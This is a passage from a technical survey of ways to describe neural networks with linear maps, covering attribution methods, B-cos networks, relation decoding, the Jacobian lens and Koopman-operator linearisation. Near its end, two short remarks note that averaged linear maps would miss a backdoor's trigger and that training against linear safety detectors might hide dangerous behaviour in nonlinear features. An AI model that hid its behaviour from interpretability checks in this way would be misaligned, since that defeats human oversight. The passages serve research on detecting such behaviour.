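| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map from a late layer) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Input times gradient | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

OMENN only slightly outperforms Chefer LRP, and it does worse than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. These results also depend on processing applied after the exact matrix is computed. Wróbel and colleagues discard all negative contributions, remove outliers and smooth what is left, so the processed map no longer adds up to the classifier's score.

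VGG-16 uses ReLUs, so OMENN's matrix is the same as the gradient. OMENN's lead of 0.20 over input times gradient on this network must therefore come from the biases or from differences in processing. Testing the unprocessed maps would show which.

A second test, on ImageNet classifiers, set random groups of pixels to zero and measured how well the explanation predicted the classifier's scores. On the vision transformer, OMENN had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.032 for the plain gradient and −0.004 for random explanations. The paper describes OMENN's result as double the second-best, but that comparison leaves out the gradient. OMENN's correlation accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation, and the gradient's for about 0.1%.

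On VGG-16, OMENN scored 0.023, behind Grad-CAM at 0.065 and LRP at 0.057. An exact map for one image can easily score poorly on this test because setting many pixels to zero moves the image far outside the linear region where the map is exact.

### What complete attributions can't tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the shares of an output assigned to the inputs can add up correctly without showing how the output responds to an input. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the output minus the average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear, in a sense unrelated to linear maps, if an input's share depends only on its own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions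 of each input.

Even with only one input, a positive share from a complete method doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the output. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x) both return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With zero as the baseline, any complete method therefore gives the input a share of 1 at x = 1 for both functions. But raising the input above 1 raises f and lowers g.

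The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how the model responds near x to changes in one input, then change the model elsewhere, where the baseline has some of its values. This lets them give that input any share they like. If we use the shares to decide between two possible responses near x, such as rising and falling, then in the worst case our rate of correct detections can't exceed our rate of false alarms, which is no better than guessing.

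The theorem applies to model classes flexible enough to allow these changes, including ordinary ReLU networks. It concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attribution methods to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

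The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because it is not complete. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. The theorem also does not apply to bias-free ReLU networks. In these networks, multiplying each input by its gradient gives complete shares with zero as the baseline, and dividing a share by its input recovers the correct slope. This works because homogeneity ties a network's output to its slopes, so one cannot change the output at the baseline while keeping the slopes near x fixed.

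Detached Jacobians fall outside the theorem for another reason. The theorem assumes that a model's shares depend only on the function it computes, but a detached Jacobian also depends on how the model computes that function. Even so, its shares are not a safe guide to what would happen if an input changed, as the GELU example shows.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on changed inputs. This is reliable but slow. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to small changes in ten pixels more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes by more than the input does.

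A separate problem arises when inputs are strongly correlated, because several models may then fit the data equally well but depend on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete. This would be a problem even if each model had only one possible local matrix.

### Training the matrix to be readable

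Another approach is to design the network so that one particular matrix has to be informative. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced B-cos networks for this purpose in 2022. A B-cos unit has no bias and a weight vector w of length 1. It computes

(w·x)·|cos(x, w)|^(B−1),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is greater than 1. With B = 2 and x = (3, 4), a unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 3·0.6 = 1.8, while a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which point the same way as x, outputs 5. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights line up with its input, so training for high scores on the correct class pushes the weights towards patterns in the images. Freezing the cosines then gives an exact matrix for the whole network, which should resemble those patterns.

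In a B-cos network, more than one matrix can reproduce the output exactly. For example, a unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.8 at the input (3, 4). Freezing the cosine gives the matrix (0.6, 0), which reproduces this output. The unit's true gradient, (0.984, −0.288), also reproduces it, by Euler's theorem, because the unit is homogeneous of degree 1. The B-cos design does give us a reason to prefer the frozen matrix, since training has shaped it.

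B-cos networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones. In the FunnyBirds tests by Wróbel and colleagues, a B-cos model classified 96% of the pictures correctly, compared with 98% for the ordinary vision transformer, and was more easily affected by background objects. Its explanations scored 0.82, below OMENN's 0.87. One set of artificial pictures isn't enough to establish how much accuracy B-cos networks lose in general. Wróbel and colleagues also object that B-cos networks need training from scratch, although a method called B-cosification converts pretrained models by fine-tuning them.

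*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) puts the matrix in the last step of the network. Its PiNets compute a coefficient for every pixel, multiply each pixel by its coefficient and add up the results, with an optional overall scale and constant. The coefficients directly produce the prediction, so there is no choice about what to freeze. However, a neural network still computes the coefficients, and Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that this moves the black box from the features to the coefficients.

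This form alone doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either, since the coefficients could simply be f(x)x/‖x‖². One of their experiments shows that training can produce something similar. They trained PiNets to detect triangles in pictures of simple shapes and checked whether the coefficients located the triangles. When a plain layer of units produced the coefficients, the network classified the pictures accurately, but its coefficients located triangles hardly better than chance. The network probably computed its answer first and then produced coefficients that added up to it.

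A convolutional decoder, which builds up the coefficients as an image, solved most of this problem. The coefficients then located the triangles better than Grad-CAM did. When the researchers tuned a brightness threshold for each method, PiNets no longer beat Grad-CAM and matched it only with extra techniques such as averaging several networks. Providing the correct triangle outlines for just 25 training pictures also improved a network's coefficients substantially. Training a PiNet took about twice as long as training an ordinary classifier.

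In one variant, the network added up the coefficients without multiplying them by the pixels. This variant worked almost as well, so the linear form was not the main reason the explanations were good. The decoder mattered more, because it forced the network to build its prediction from scores for each part of the image.

Lobet and Chiaromonte also trained a PiNet on satellite images, giving it only the total flooded and unflooded area in each image. They compared its coefficients with hand-drawn flood maps and with the output of a similar network trained on such maps. For flooded land, the overlap with the true area, as a share of the combined area, was 0.256 for the PiNet and 0.332 for the other network. For unflooded land, it was 0.819 and 0.814. This comparison is much stronger evidence than exact reconstruction, because the coefficients could have added up to the right area without showing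 where the water was.

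## Fixed linear maps fitted to a trained network

Every exact matrix for a transformer, including Golden's detached Jacobian, is valid for only one input. If we accept some error, one matrix can cover many inputs, and we can test it on inputs we didn't use to make it. Such matrices predict a surprising amount of what language models do, although some of the highest scores come mostly from the residual connection.

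### Fitting and averaging

There are two common ways to obtain the matrix. The first is least squares. We run the network, or part of it, on many inputs and choose the M and b that make the average squared error of Mx + b as small as possible. The solution for M is

M = Cov(f(x), x)·Cov(x)⁻¹,

where Cov(x) records how the input's entries vary together and Cov(f(x), x) records how the outputs vary with them. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the outputs' variance that the map reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a map that always predicts the average output.

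The second way is to compute the Jacobian at many inputs and take the average. If f is affine, both methods give the same matrix, but they can differ greatly if f curves. Suppose f(x) = tanh(3x), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the data are the two points x = −1 and x = 1. The outputs are −0.995 and 0.995, so the least-squares slope is 0.995. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, so the average derivative is only 0.03. Least squares captures the change in output between the inputs, which the averaged Jacobian misses because it depends only on the slope at each one.

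The methods agree again if the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which would also include points on the steep part of the step. Stein's lemma then gives Cov(f(x), x) = E[J(x)]·Cov(x), where E[J(x)] is the average Jacobian, so M = E[J(x)]. For a single ReLU with a standard normal input, both slopes are ½ because the unit is on for half of the inputs.

Least squares and the Jacobian can also give different matrices when the matrix receives only part of the network's input. Suppose a model's output depends only on one token's vector, and a second token's vector usually resembles the first. A least-squares map from the second vector will predict the output fairly well, but the Jacobian with respect to that vector is zero. The Jacobian is better for predicting the effect of a small change, even though least squares is better for predicting an output from whatever we can observe.

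### Why successive layers look linear

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted a matrix that maps the vectors entering each transformer layer to the vectors leaving it. They centred both sets of vectors, scaled each to a total squared length of 1, and defined the linearity score as 1 minus the smallest squared error any matrix can achieve, which is the same as R². The scores were close to 0.99 for models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families.

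The residual connection accounts for much of the linear fit's high score. Suppose a layer adds to each vector an unrelated vector one tenth as long. The identity matrix, which predicts that the layer adds nothing, then leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained. It scores about 0.99 even if no matrix can predict any of what the layer adds.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that real layers add comparatively short vectors to their inputs. When they subtracted each layer's input from its output and fitted a linear map to only the difference, the scores fell considerably. They describe near-linearity as exclusive to transformer decoders, the type of transformer that generates text, but they mostly tested decoders. Any residual network whose blocks make small changes to their inputs would also score as nearly linear, for the same reason.

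The score also gives more weight to large entries. A few massive activations that pass unchanged from layer to layer could account for most of the variance and so most of the score. Small errors can also add up over many layers. If each of 32 layers replaced an independent 1% of the variance, about 72% of the original would remain.

*How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) fits a linear map from each feed-forward layer's input to its output, leaving out the residual connection. It concludes that the model doesn't simply bypass the nonlinear function and behave linearly.

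Replacing a layer with its linear fit and measuring the whole model's predictions is a better test than the score. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers one after another, with or without putting trained linear replacements in their place. Removing a few layers made little difference, and the replacements preserved the model's predictions better than removal alone. This result is useful for making models smaller, but if removing a layer barely changes the predictions, a good linear fit to that layer is little evidence of how the model works.

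The score with the residual connection gradually fell during pretraining. The score without it rose during fine-tuning in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors in successive layers to point in similar directions. The layers became less linear, even though their inputs and outputs were more alike. For a model with 650 million parameters, the average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that the model compensates for the penalty by making what each layer adds to its input more nonlinear, but they haven't tested this.

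### Adding a second-order term

For a network with one hidden layer, we can compute the best linear fit from the weights without running any data through it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, assume that the inputs are Gaussian, with a known mean and covariance. The value of each hidden unit before its activation is then Gaussian too, and there are formulas for its average output and average slope. By Stein's lemma, the best matrix is

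M = W₂·D·W₁,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the units' average slopes. For a ReLU network, this is the local matrix with each 0 or 1 in the mask replaced by the probability that the unit is on. The layer product from earlier is the special case in which every unit is always on.

Belrose and Rigg chose the Gaussian because it assumes as little as possible about the data beyond the mean and covariance. They hope the fit will therefore reflect the network rather than peculiarities of one dataset. Their method also covers gated layers such as SwiGLU, and inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

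A quadratic fit adds a term for every product of two inputs, x_i·x_j. For a single ReLU with a standard normal input, the linear fit explains 73% of the output's variance and the quadratic fit explains 97%. For a classifier, the quadratic part of a class score is xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Each eigenvector of Q is an input pattern, so we can view it as a picture when the inputs are images. The pattern counts for or against the class in proportion to the square of how strongly it is present in the input.

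Belrose and Rigg tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits. They used a mixture of Gaussians that matched the mean and covariance of each digit's images. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fit began to worsen sharply between training steps 500 and 1,000 and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. They interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of pixels.

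They also tested whether the network relies on the directions that the linear fit finds. The fit has ten singular directions in the 784-dimensional space of images, as many as the network has outputs. Removing the top four from every image reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, though people could still read the digits. If the fit had captured only irrelevant correlations, removing its directions would not have had this effect.

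The quadratic method doesn't scale well. An MNIST image has 307,720 products of two pixels, and their covariance matrix has nearly 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the quadratic fit for a simpler Gaussian and improved it with gradient descent. They suggest applying the method to the feed-forward layers of transformers, whose inputs may be much less like a mixture of Gaussians than MNIST is.

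### One matrix for a type of fact

To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a language model has to map a person to an instrument. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single affine map can do this for every musician, and whether similar maps exist for other relations, such as the one between a country and its capital.

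The input to the map is s, the vector at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer. The output is o, the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next word. Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian of o with respect to s for eight examples of a relation and averaged the eight matrices to get W. They averaged o − Js over the same examples to get the bias b. The map is

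o ≈ βWs + b,

where β is one number for the whole model, which they added because W alone underestimated how much the output changes.

The study tested linear maps for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts that the model got right. A map's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which its first token matches the model's. Faithfulness was above 50% for 48% of the relations. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Failures were most common when the answers were names of people or companies, possibly because there are too many such names to encode linearly in one layer.

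Average faithfulness was 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25, the value used for GPT-J. With β = 0, the map ignores the subject, but it still matched the model 17% of the time because some relations have only a few common answers.

The tanh example helps to explain why W is too small. Hernandez and colleagues found that the real change in output between two subjects was about 2.5 times the change W predicts for athletes' sports, and 4.2 times for capitals. The model's output seems to change more steeply between subjects than at them, so an average of slopes at the subjects would underestimate this change. They also attribute the problem to normalisation, which doesn't pass on changes in a vector's length.

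A least-squares regression on the same eight examples did worse than the averaged Jacobian, even though it fits differences between subjects directly. Eight pairs of vectors contain information about at most eight input directions, and GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries. A Jacobian describes the effect of every input direction, so even one example gives a complete matrix.

A map can predict the model's answers without describing anything the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues tested for this by using the map to edit the model's answers. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", they took the difference between the two output vectors, used an approximate inverse of W to find the corresponding change in s, and applied that change inside the model. GPT-J then wrote that Miles Davis plays the "guitar live with his band". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, but this figure is somewhat optimistic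 because the researchers chose the layer and the rank of the inverse separately for each relation to maximise success.

The maps can also recover facts that are missing from a model's output. If a prompt includes two statements that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J will usually complete a third with "Oslo". On nearly 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time, but applying the relation's map to the vector for the subject (here, "England") gave a correct top answer 54% of the time.

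### What makes a relation linear

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. The paper argues that the difference depends mostly on what the subject's vector already contains and less on the relation.

The evidence comes from a matrix computed without using any relation. It is the average of the Jacobians for subjects of the same type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for". Decoding each subject's vector with this matrix gives a ranking of words. Across 28 relations, those for which the model's answers ranked higher tended to have greater faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74. So a relation tends to be linear if the model is already likely to output its answer when describing the subject.

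High faithfulness sometimes means only that the question is easy. The map for a person's university was much more faithful than the ranking predicted, but for 54 of the 91 people, the first token of the model's answer was "University". A first name's gender was also easy, because there are only two possible answers.

### The Jacobian lens

Averaging over eight examples gives a map for one relation, so averaging over ordinary text might give a map for a model's general tendencies. Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. As Murphy and Brostow explain, we construct it by taking the layer-ℓ vector at one position and differentiating the final-layer vectors at that position and all later positions with respect to it. We sum these Jacobians and average the sums over many positions and texts to get a single matrix, J_ℓ.

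Let u_t be the row of the model's output matrix that scores token t, with the linear parts of the final normalisation folded in. The token's J-lens vector is

v_t = J_ℓᵀu_t.

Adding a small vector δ at layer ℓ changes the token's score by v_t·δ on average. This change is summed over the current and later positions, with the normalisation denominator held fixed. The vectors for all tokens together form the model's J-space. Murphy and Brostow note that Gurnee and colleagues use this name more narrowly, for sums of J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights.

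Two older lenses use different matrices. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), this is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens uses an affine map for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions, whereas the Jacobian lens uses an averaged derivative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds the tuned lens useful mainly for reading predictions and the J-lens vectors useful for changing them, as we would expect from this difference.

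Researchers also use J-lens vectors to describe other directions in a model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) approximates a direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, so that a short list of words can describe the direction.

Averaging hides any effect that depends on context. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The Jacobian lens therefore favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts. To recover some of the lost detail, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. This is closer to a ReLU network, which has a separate linear map for each region. The lens also works best within a certain range of layers. Because it deals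 with single tokens, it has trouble with concepts that have no one-word name.

Rohweder and colleagues checked readouts of this type against the model's own writing. They had the model write freely about each subject and counted how often it mentioned the correct answer to a question about that subject. For 14 relations, they compared this with how often the answer was in the top five words from their own version of the lens, and found a rank correlation of 0.57. The model mentioned a city's country 96% of the time, and the country was in the lens's top five words 71% of the time. For universities, the figures were 32% and zero, which again may partly be due to answers that start with "University".

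### Comparing models through their Jacobians

Murphy and Brostow used J-spaces to test whether different models respond to changes in similar ways. They first compared the angles between words' J-lens vectors in 23 language models from five families. Their similarity measure averages 0 for unrelated models and equals 1 if the patterns of angles are identical except for scale. It rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.

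Much of this similarity comes from the models' output matrices, which scored 0.64 alone, rather than from the layers in between. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers of ten models with random ones but kept the trained output matrices, the score was still 0.57, because the residual connections pass the output directions back through the random layers. The trained layers contribute the remaining 0.21.

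They then looked for a rotation that turns one model's J-lens vectors into another's. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others by adding each word's rotated vector to the second model's internal vectors. This should promote the word itself and also related words, so pushing towards "dog" should help "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, the rotated vector's effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of the second model's own vector for the same word. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so a rotation captures most of what a linear map can transfer between the models.

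Rotations also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B a picture made of two dog photos side by side. They subtracted a language model's vector for the original animal from its vector for another animal or object, rotated the difference, and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal vectors for one half of the picture. In 92% of these tests, Qwen3-VL's output named the new animal or object for that half alone. This kind of steering also worked without the language model's Jacobian. In tests on whole images, the language model's plain output vectors changed the answer 78% of the time, compared with 84% for J-lens vectors.

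Because Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, the study also tested 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. Rotated vectors from language models raised the intended class's score in every pairing, and rotated vectors from the classifiers also worked in the language models. But the effect was 20–23% as large as with the receiving model's own vector, and about two thirds of it was shared with closely related classes. Image models trained without labels or text did not align with language models in this way.

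Normalisation may partly explain why a rotation is enough. Without it, we could stretch a model's internal coordinates in any direction and undo the change in the next layer's weights, so the angles between vectors would be arbitrary. RMSNorm divides by the vector's length, and only rotations and uniform scaling preserve this operation, so the model's computation fixes the angles. This explains why the comparison makes sense, but not why separately trained models should agree. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models learn similar relationships between concepts because they learn from the same world.

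### Do the layers' Jacobians line up?

An averaged Jacobian is most informative when the individual Jacobians are alike. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity for single layers in more than 30 language models. The measurements leave out the residual connection, which adds the identity matrix to every Jacobian, so the similarity can't come from that matrix.

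To compare two Jacobians, J and J′, they take the top K singular directions of J′, with outputs U′ and inputs V′, and compute

A = U′ᵀJV′.

If J and J′ share their singular directions, A is the diagonal matrix of J's top singular values. The coupling score is 1 minus the ratio of A's distance from that diagonal matrix to the sum of the singular values.

In trained models, the Jacobians of different layers were clearly coupled, as were the Jacobians for different tokens. The coupling between layers was absent in untrained models, emerged during training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Layers that share directions can reinforce one another. If the input and output directions also coincide and each layer adds 10% along one of them, the component along that direction will be about 17 times as large after 30 layers. Aubry and colleagues found that the vectors' lengths grow roughly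 exponentially with depth.

Models with stronger coupling also scored higher on standard benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. Coupling was more strongly related to these scores than parameter count, depth or width were. However, different organisations trained the models on different data. Better training may have increased both the coupling and the scores, so we can't conclude that coupling itself improves a model.

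Aubry and colleagues use "linearity" to mean how close a token's vectors in successive layers come to lying on a straight line. They report that it increases with training, which does not contradict the fall in linearity that Razzhigaev and colleagues found during pretraining. A highly nonlinear function could produce a straight path, and a linear map that rotates its input would produce a curved one.

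### Are deep networks almost linear?

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* makes the broadest claim of this kind and lists a lot of circumstantial evidence for it. Moving in a straight line through the internal space of an image generator can add sunglasses or long hair to a face. Simple classifiers can detect many concepts from a network's internal vectors, and erasing a few directions can often remove a concept. Averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned models often gives a working model, and small low-rank changes to the weights can edit a fact the model has learned.

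This evidence concerns features and weights rather than the map from input to output. Successfully averaging two models' weights, for example, is not evidence that either model is linear in its input. Beren, who wrote the essay, guesses in the comments that networks are "90% linear" in how they represent features, but says the guess is uncalibrated. One critic calls the argument a non sequitur. Another suggests that researchers may see linear structure everywhere because they know linear methods best. Another comment cites work on erasing concepts from a model's internal vectors, which found that the concepts had nonlinear components. Nonlinear methods could erase parts of a concept, but other nonlinear methods could still extract information about it from what was left.

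The experiments with fitted maps support only the claim that good linear approximations exist for some relations, some layers and the average effect of many directions. We have to test each case, because the maps work for capitals but not for chief executives, even though the model can state both kinds of fact correctly.

A linear map with an excellent average fit can still fail on the inputs that matter most. Suppose a function returns its input unchanged, except that it reverses the sign of one input in a thousand, chosen at random. The best linear fit has an R² of 0.996 but gives the wrong sign for every reversed input. Similarly, a matrix averaged over ordinary text would contain little or no trace of a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

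Razzhigaev and colleagues found signs of such exceptions in some layers of OPT-1.3B, where the linear fit was accurate for most tokens but had very large errors for a few. They suggest that rare features on these tokens strongly influence the model's behaviour. It would help if papers reported the largest errors of a linear fit as well as the average, and whether replacing the layer with the fit changes the model's output on the tokens with the largest errors.

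Beren's essay raises the same worry about its own evidence. We may find mostly linear features because those are the ones we can recognise. If developers train models to look safe to tools that detect only linear features, the training might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear ones.

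## Making a network linear by changing coordinates

A matrix fitted to a network in its original coordinates has errors wherever the network curves. Sometimes a change of coordinates removes these errors completely. For example, multiplication is not linear, but taking logarithms of the inputs and the output turns multiplication of positive numbers into a linear map with the matrix (1, 1), because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂.

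When a network multiplies 3 by 4, taking base-10 logarithms turns the product into a sum, 1.08 = 0.48 + 0.60, in which the 3 has a share of 44%. This is a share of log 12 rather than of 12 itself, and it depends on the units. If the 3 were a length in metres, measuring it in centimetres would raise its share to 80%.

### Adding coordinates

Bernard Koopman described a general way to do this in 1931. Suppose a system moves from state s to state F(s) at each step. An observable is any function φ that assigns a number to each state. The Koopman operator turns φ into a new observable whose value at s is φ(F(s)), the value φ will have one step later. The operator is linear even if F is not, because applying it to a sum of two observables gives the sum of their later values. But the space of observables is generally infinite-dimensional, so the operator generally can't be written as a finite matrix.

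In practice, researchers choose a finite list of observables, called a dictionary, and replace the state with the longer vector of their values, which is called lifting. For example, the map F(x, y) = (2x, 3y + x²) becomes linear when we lift (x, y) to (x, y, x²). The next lifted vector is (2x, 3y + x², 4x²). Each of its entries is a weighted sum of the old entries, so multiplying the old vector by the matrix with rows (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 4) gives the new one exactly. If the state starts at (1, 2), the first three lifted vectors are (1, 2, 1), (2, 7, 4) and (4, 25, 16), and the first two entries of each are the true state.

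This works because advancing x² produces only a multiple of x², so the list is closed. Most lists are not closed. For F(x) = x², predicting x requires x², predicting x² requires x⁴, and so on without end. If x is positive, however, the single observable log x is enough, since it doubles at each step. The result therefore depends heavily on choosing the right observables, and there is no general method for finding them.

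If the list isn't closed, we can still fit the best matrix by ordinary least squares, using the lifted vectors in place of the original ones. *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation* (Kimura and Ohkubo, 2026) describes this standard method. The amount of computation depends on the length of the list. With 20 inputs, the list has 231 entries for products of up to two inputs and 1,771 for products of up to three, counting the constant 1 and the inputs themselves. For whole images the list is far longer, as it was for the quadratic fits in the previous section.

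Researchers apply this to a neural network by treating depth as time and each layer as a step. The analogy suits networks that read a sequence one item at a time, updating a hidden state at each step. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2021) computed approximate Koopman matrices for such states. The analogy is less natural for an ordinary deep network, where F changes at each step because every layer has its own weights.

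### Replacing one layer

Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) tested lifting on single layers of small trained networks, in work later published as *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (2026). They lifted the state using delay coordinates, which stack several successive states into one vector.

The sequence 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, … shows why stacking helps. A 0 can be followed by 1 or −1, so we can't predict the next number from the 0 alone. But each number is the negative of the one two places earlier, so a matrix can advance the pair (previous, current) to (current, −previous).

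A layer has only one input and one output, so it doesn't provide a sequence to stack. Aswani and colleagues created a sequence by inserting ten ReLU layers. They then fitted the matrix with dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a form of least squares that finds the matrix that maps each lifted vector to the next. DMD usually keeps only the strongest singular directions in the data, which makes the matrix smaller and less sensitive to noise.

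They replaced layers in two networks, one trained on MNIST and one trained on Yin-Yang, a dataset of points in a yin-yang symbol, divided into three classes. The table shows the accuracy for each replaced layer.

| Dataset | Original network | With a layer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Yin-Yang | 98.4% | 91.3%, 75.8% or 97.3% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 92.0%, 94.8% or 95.8% |

The abstract gives only the best result for each dataset. Even in these cases, the error rate rises from 1.6% to 2.7% on Yin-Yang and from 2.8% to 4.2% on MNIST. The worst Yin-Yang result shows that the method can fail badly on a very small network.

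The matrix acts linearly on the delay coordinates. These coordinates come from ReLU layers, which are nonlinear, so they are not linear functions of the original layer's input.

### Replacing all the middle layers

Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, replaced all the nonlinear middle layers of trained classifiers with a single matrix. They report that accuracy remained good enough even after they removed many of the matrix's entries.

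Kimura and Ohkubo tested this method on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 20 units each. The first hidden layer has no ReLU, so it compresses the image linearly to 20 numbers. The method forms a lifted vector from products of up to two or three of these numbers, then fits a matrix that predicts the last hidden layer from that vector. Multiplying this matrix by the output weights gives a single matrix that maps the lifted vector to the class scores.

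They also propose a version that doesn't use the network's internals. It compresses each image using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, then trains the matrix to match both the network's output probabilities and the correct labels. The network itself had a test accuracy of 95.88%.

| Coordinates before lifting | How the matrix is found | Products of up to two | Products of up to three |
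|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Least squares | 93.96% | 95.89% |
| Principal components | Least squares | 93.25% | 95.86% |
| Principal components | Training on the network's outputs and the labels | 95.98% | 96.77% |

These classifiers are accurate, but they may describe the network poorly. The last one is more accurate than the network it was meant to represent, so it must disagree with the network on some images. The least-squares versions do almost equally well with or without the network's own first layer. Two classifiers that are each about 95.9% accurate could disagree on up to 8.2% of the images, so comparing their answers image by image would be a better test.

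Kimura and Ohkubo's version of ResNet18, a much larger network, was less accurate than the original on both MNIST and the harder Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Their main goal is efficiency. Optical chips can multiply by a matrix using very little energy, but nonlinear functions are difficult to implement on them, so a network with one simple nonlinear step at the start would suit these chips.

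### Learned coordinates and transformers

We can train a network to find the observables instead of choosing them by hand. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) train an encoder, a matrix and a decoder to predict a late layer's vectors from an early layer's. Applying the matrix in smaller steps produces intermediate vectors, in which the classes gradually separate much as they do in the original network. Aswani and Jabari could also make this substitute model forget a chosen class in Yin-Yang or MNIST by editing the matrix.

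Aswani and Jabari also add a penalty that encourages the encoder to preserve distances between points. They use it to preserve the shape of the data, but it also limits how much of the computation the encoder can do in place of the matrix.

In large language models, adding coordinates has so far been less successful. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) used DMD without lifting to fit one matrix per exam subject, across 57 subjects, to all the layer transitions in Qwen2.5-3B. On five subjects, the average error was 19% of the length of the next layer's vector. Copying the previous layer's vector gave an error of 24.5%, so most of the accuracy comes from the residual connection, as it did for the fitted maps in the previous section. The matrix predicted the middle layers best. It explained essentially none of the first transition and 73% of the last.

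Kayal and Dashti then tried a lifting based on Gaussian functions of the distance between vectors. Its error was at least 64%, and in some settings over 1,000%, far worse than always predicting zero. A lifting that keeps the original coordinates and adds new ones can always fit the data at least as well as a plain matrix, so errors this large probably come from the kind of functions they used or how they fitted them. The result therefore doesn't show that lifting can't work for language models.

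Attention causes a more basic problem, because a token's next vector depends on other tokens as well as its own vector. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) therefore treats each token's path through the layers as a controlled system, meaning one that receives outside inputs. The resulting matrix can describe how a token's vector changes given those inputs, but it does not explain where the inputs come from.

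According to Kayal and Dashti, Aswani and Jabari have also used DMD to test whether a matrix can replace whole blocks of a vision transformer. The aim is to make the model smaller, which doesn't require knowing what the blocks compute.

### A matrix between two invertible networks

Lifting adds coordinates and usually gives an approximation. Another option is to keep the number of coordinates the same and build the network so that it is exactly linear in them. Berman and colleagues introduced such networks, called Linearizers, in 2025. As *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a Linearizer computes

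f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A·g_x(x)),

where A is a matrix and g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks.

A network can be invertible even if it is highly nonlinear. One common design splits a vector into two parts, leaves the first unchanged, and adds a function of the first to the second. Subtracting the same function reverses this, however complicated the function is. For example, g(x, y) = (x, y − x²) has the inverse (x, y + x²).

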